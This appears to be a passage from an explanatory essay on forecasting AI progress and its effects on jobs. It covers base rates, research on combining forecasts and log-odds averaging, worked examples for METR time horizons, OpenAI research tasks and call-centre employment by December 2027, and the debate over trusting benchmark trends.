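Questions about products and employment seldom come with a long data series, but they do have precedents, which can supply a base rate: how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before. In 1993 a telecommunications group asked Vanston's firm when American households would buy high-definition televisions. The firm assumed that buyers would wait for an industry standard, which it expected in 1995. It forecast that 1% of households would own a set five years after the standard, and that sales would then follow the path of colour television. In early 2003 Vanston put ownership at between 1% and 2%, so sales were perhaps a year or two behind the forecast.

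John Fisher and Robert Pry turned this kind of analogy into a formula in 1971. They found that when a new technology replaces an old one, the log-odds of its market share tend to rise in a straight line. In the survey of Texas firms, the share using AI rose from 40% to two-thirds in the two years to May 2026. Extending the log-odds in a straight line gives about 83% for December 2027. That figure counts any use, however slight, and firms usually change how they work long after they first use a technology.

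For jobs, the useful base rate is how fast occupations shrank after technology took over much of their work. After customers began booking travel online, the number of travel agents in the United States fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to about 74,000 in 2014, or 3.6% a year. Bank teller jobs fell by more than a third over roughly a dozen years, a similar pace. A forecast that an occupation will halve in two years implies a fall of 29% a year, about eight times as fast. AI could be that different, but the forecaster needs a reason to expect it.

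### Research on combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts of the same quantity usually beats picking one, for reasons John Bates and Clive Granger explained in 1969. If a trend line's typical error is 1 unit, an expert's is 1.5 units, and the two errors are uncorrelated, a plain average has a typical error of 0.90. The best weights, 69% on the trend and 31% on the expert, reduce it only to 0.83. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plain average has a typical error of 1.09, which is worse than the trend alone. An expert who has already looked at the trend therefore adds less than an expert with separate information.

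Robert Clemen reviewed about 200 studies in 1989 and found that simple averages of forecasts did well against more complicated combinations. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best weights should in theory be more accurate. The likely explanation is that forecasters have to estimate those weights from past errors, and a short record gives poor estimates. AI forecasters have very short records. The AI Futures forecasters had to use judgement to weight their three methods of estimating a date, because none of the methods had a series of past forecasts to score.

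Combining forecasts also helps when all of them come from statistical methods. In the M4 competition of 2018, teams forecast 100,000 time series, mostly from business, economics and demography, and 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods.

Formulas tend to do slightly better than experts who have the same information. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a comparison of the two across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Those studies concerned diagnoses and human behaviour, where past cases resemble new ones more closely than they do in AI.

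Many companies let staff adjust sales forecasts produced by a formula. A 2009 study by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecast, probably because staff had specific information, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments often made it worse, and upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones. The equivalent advice for someone extrapolating an AI trend is to adjust the forecast only for news that justifies a large change.

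Another option is to have the expert and the model forecast separately and then average their forecasts. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested this in 1990 on sales forecasts by company managers, and found that weighting the model and the manager equally was more accurate than using either alone.

Probabilities need a different kind of average. A common method averages their log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

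Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are the separate forecasts, *p* is the combined one, and the weights *w* add up to 1. For example, a trend model using the 2022 superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their direct answers gave 3.75%. The plain average of the two is 28%, and averaging their log-odds with equal weights gives 17%. On the log-odds scale, moving from 1% to 0.1% is as large a step as moving from 50% to 9%, so a very confident forecast shifts the result a lot. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

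Which average is right depends on why the forecasts differ. If forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, averaging their log-odds is usually better. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found this for geopolitical questions, especially when they also moved the result further from 50% to allow for evidence that each forecaster lacked. But if one of two models is right and the other is worthless, with even odds on which, the correct forecast by the rules of probability is the plain average of their probabilities, which is 28% for 2070.

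### Three questions for December 2027

The weights and probabilities here are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic works, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

*Will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, one working month, by the end of December 2027?* The target is the trend itself, so no conversion assumption is needed. The starting point is about 40 hours, since Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about one working week. Thirteen months of growth from there gives very different results at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November and at the 7 months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025:

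2^(13/3.6) ≈ 12, or about 490 hours

2^(13/7) ≈ 3.6, or about 145 hours

The horizon passes 167 hours in early July 2027 at the faster rate and around the start of February 2028 at the slower rate.

Growth has been fast since about the start of 2024, a period nearly three times as long as the forecast covers, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the growth rate makes up just over a quarter of the expected squared error. Measurement error is a bigger worry. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that such errors could change a time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The errors would largely cancel out if METR used the same tasks in December 2027, because they would affect the start and end of the forecast alike, but METR revised its tasks twice in 2026.

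METR might also not publish an estimate for the best model. It doesn't promise a complete record, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without an estimate. Suppose the trend alone gives a probability of 90%, and a forecaster who allows for a slowdown or a missing measurement says 60%. With a weight of 0.8 on the trend, the combined probability is 86%.

One question for forecasters is whether OpenAI's agents will finish at least 80% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them, without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents do the company's own work, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the share was 46% in November. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models. In September, Fortune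 (2026) reported that a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Going from 46% to 80% is a large step in terms of task length. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, or 16 after an adjustment. Raising it to three hours would take 11-fold to 15-fold growth. METR's recent trend would give about 12-fold growth by the deadline. If horizons for real work grew as fast as horizons on the benchmark, the chance of reaching three hours by then would be about even.

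The evidence on that condition, the conversion assumption, is mixed. Naam found much slower growth in OpenAI's real work between June and October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. But Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests of AI, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. If the trend gives 50% and judgement 20%, and this one assumption halves the trend's weight to 0.4, the combined probability is 30%.

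*Will worldwide call-centre employment, as Revelio Labs counts it, be at least 10% below its December 2023 peak?* Employment was 5.3% below the peak in the October 2026 report, and at the same pace it would be between 7% and 8% below by the deadline. To reach 10%, it would have to fall by a little over 4% a year, faster than travel agents lost their jobs. This is possible because high staff turnover would let employers cut that quickly without layoffs.

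Getting from time horizons to this answer takes at least three assumptions: that AI handles callers as well as it handles code, that employers buy it and reorganise around it, and that cheaper support does not lead companies to offer much more of it. Halving the trend's weight for each of these three reduces it from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose an enthusiast who applies the time-horizon trend directly to call centres says 60%, and a forecaster who uses employment data and base rates says 12%. The combined probability is then 15%.

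| Question for December 2027 | Conversion assumptions | From the AI trend | From judgement and base rates | Weight on the AI trend | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon of 167 hours | 0 | 90% | 60% | 0.8 | 86% |
| 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks done unaided | 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 30% |
| Call-centre employment 10% below its peak | 3 | 60% | 12% | 0.1 | 15% |

*Illustrative numbers, combined by log-odds.*

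Equal weights would give 31% for call centres. Research on combining forecasts supports equal weights, but those studies combined forecasts of the same quantity. The trend here forecasts only time horizons, and the enthusiast's 60% is mostly a guess about the three assumptions. A good study of how AI ability has affected call-centre hiring would justify giving the 60% more weight.

### Where forecasters disagree

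Some forecasters would give trends much more weight. Mowshowitz writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human help, is perhaps less than a year away. He sees no clear bottleneck but allows that one could appear. METR defends its exponential curve by arguing that it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-curve would have to level off at some point, and METR argues that this point can't be estimated from data showing no slowdown. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

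The best evidence for relying on trends is the recent record. People who expected progress on test scores and task lengths to slow have mostly forecast too low, and task lengths have grown faster than METR's original trend line. This supports giving the trend a high weight on the time-horizon question. It is much weaker support for extrapolating trends in jobs, where forecasts of rapid change have usually been too high.

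Others think that the current metrics are misleading. Naam accepts that forecasters did their best before real-world data existed, but argues that they should now switch to it. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of tasks that AI can handle by a factor of 111 inside OpenAI and 114 inside Google. Gregory Lewis goes further, arguing in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has equal units.

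Company data can mislead too, because if staff give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. There may also be no replacement for the benchmark for some time. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks, says much more research is needed. Someone who shares Naam's view could accept a probability of 86% for the time-horizon question and still put the research-task question well below 30%.

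Sarma and colleagues would put less effort into estimating probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they recommend using AI forecasts in the same way, to build scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. They also want forecasts to say how the outcome would change under different decisions, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% chance whether a policy would help.

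Sempere, who also thinks forecasts should serve particular decisions, doubts that scenarios are an improvement. Scenario planners may assume even more firmly that they know what form events will take, and may be unable to notice when none of their scenarios fits. Probabilities also affect whether preparation is worthwhile. If preparing costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 10, preparing is worthwhile for an event with a 15% chance but not for one with a 5% chance.

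Sarma and colleagues partly answer the worry about missed signs by asking planners to set triggers in advance. One trigger is AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. A METR time horizon of 167 hours would seem to meet the software trigger, yet agents might still need help with an afternoon's work at OpenAI. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand whether a benchmark result is enough or whether a company must have handed such work over to AI.
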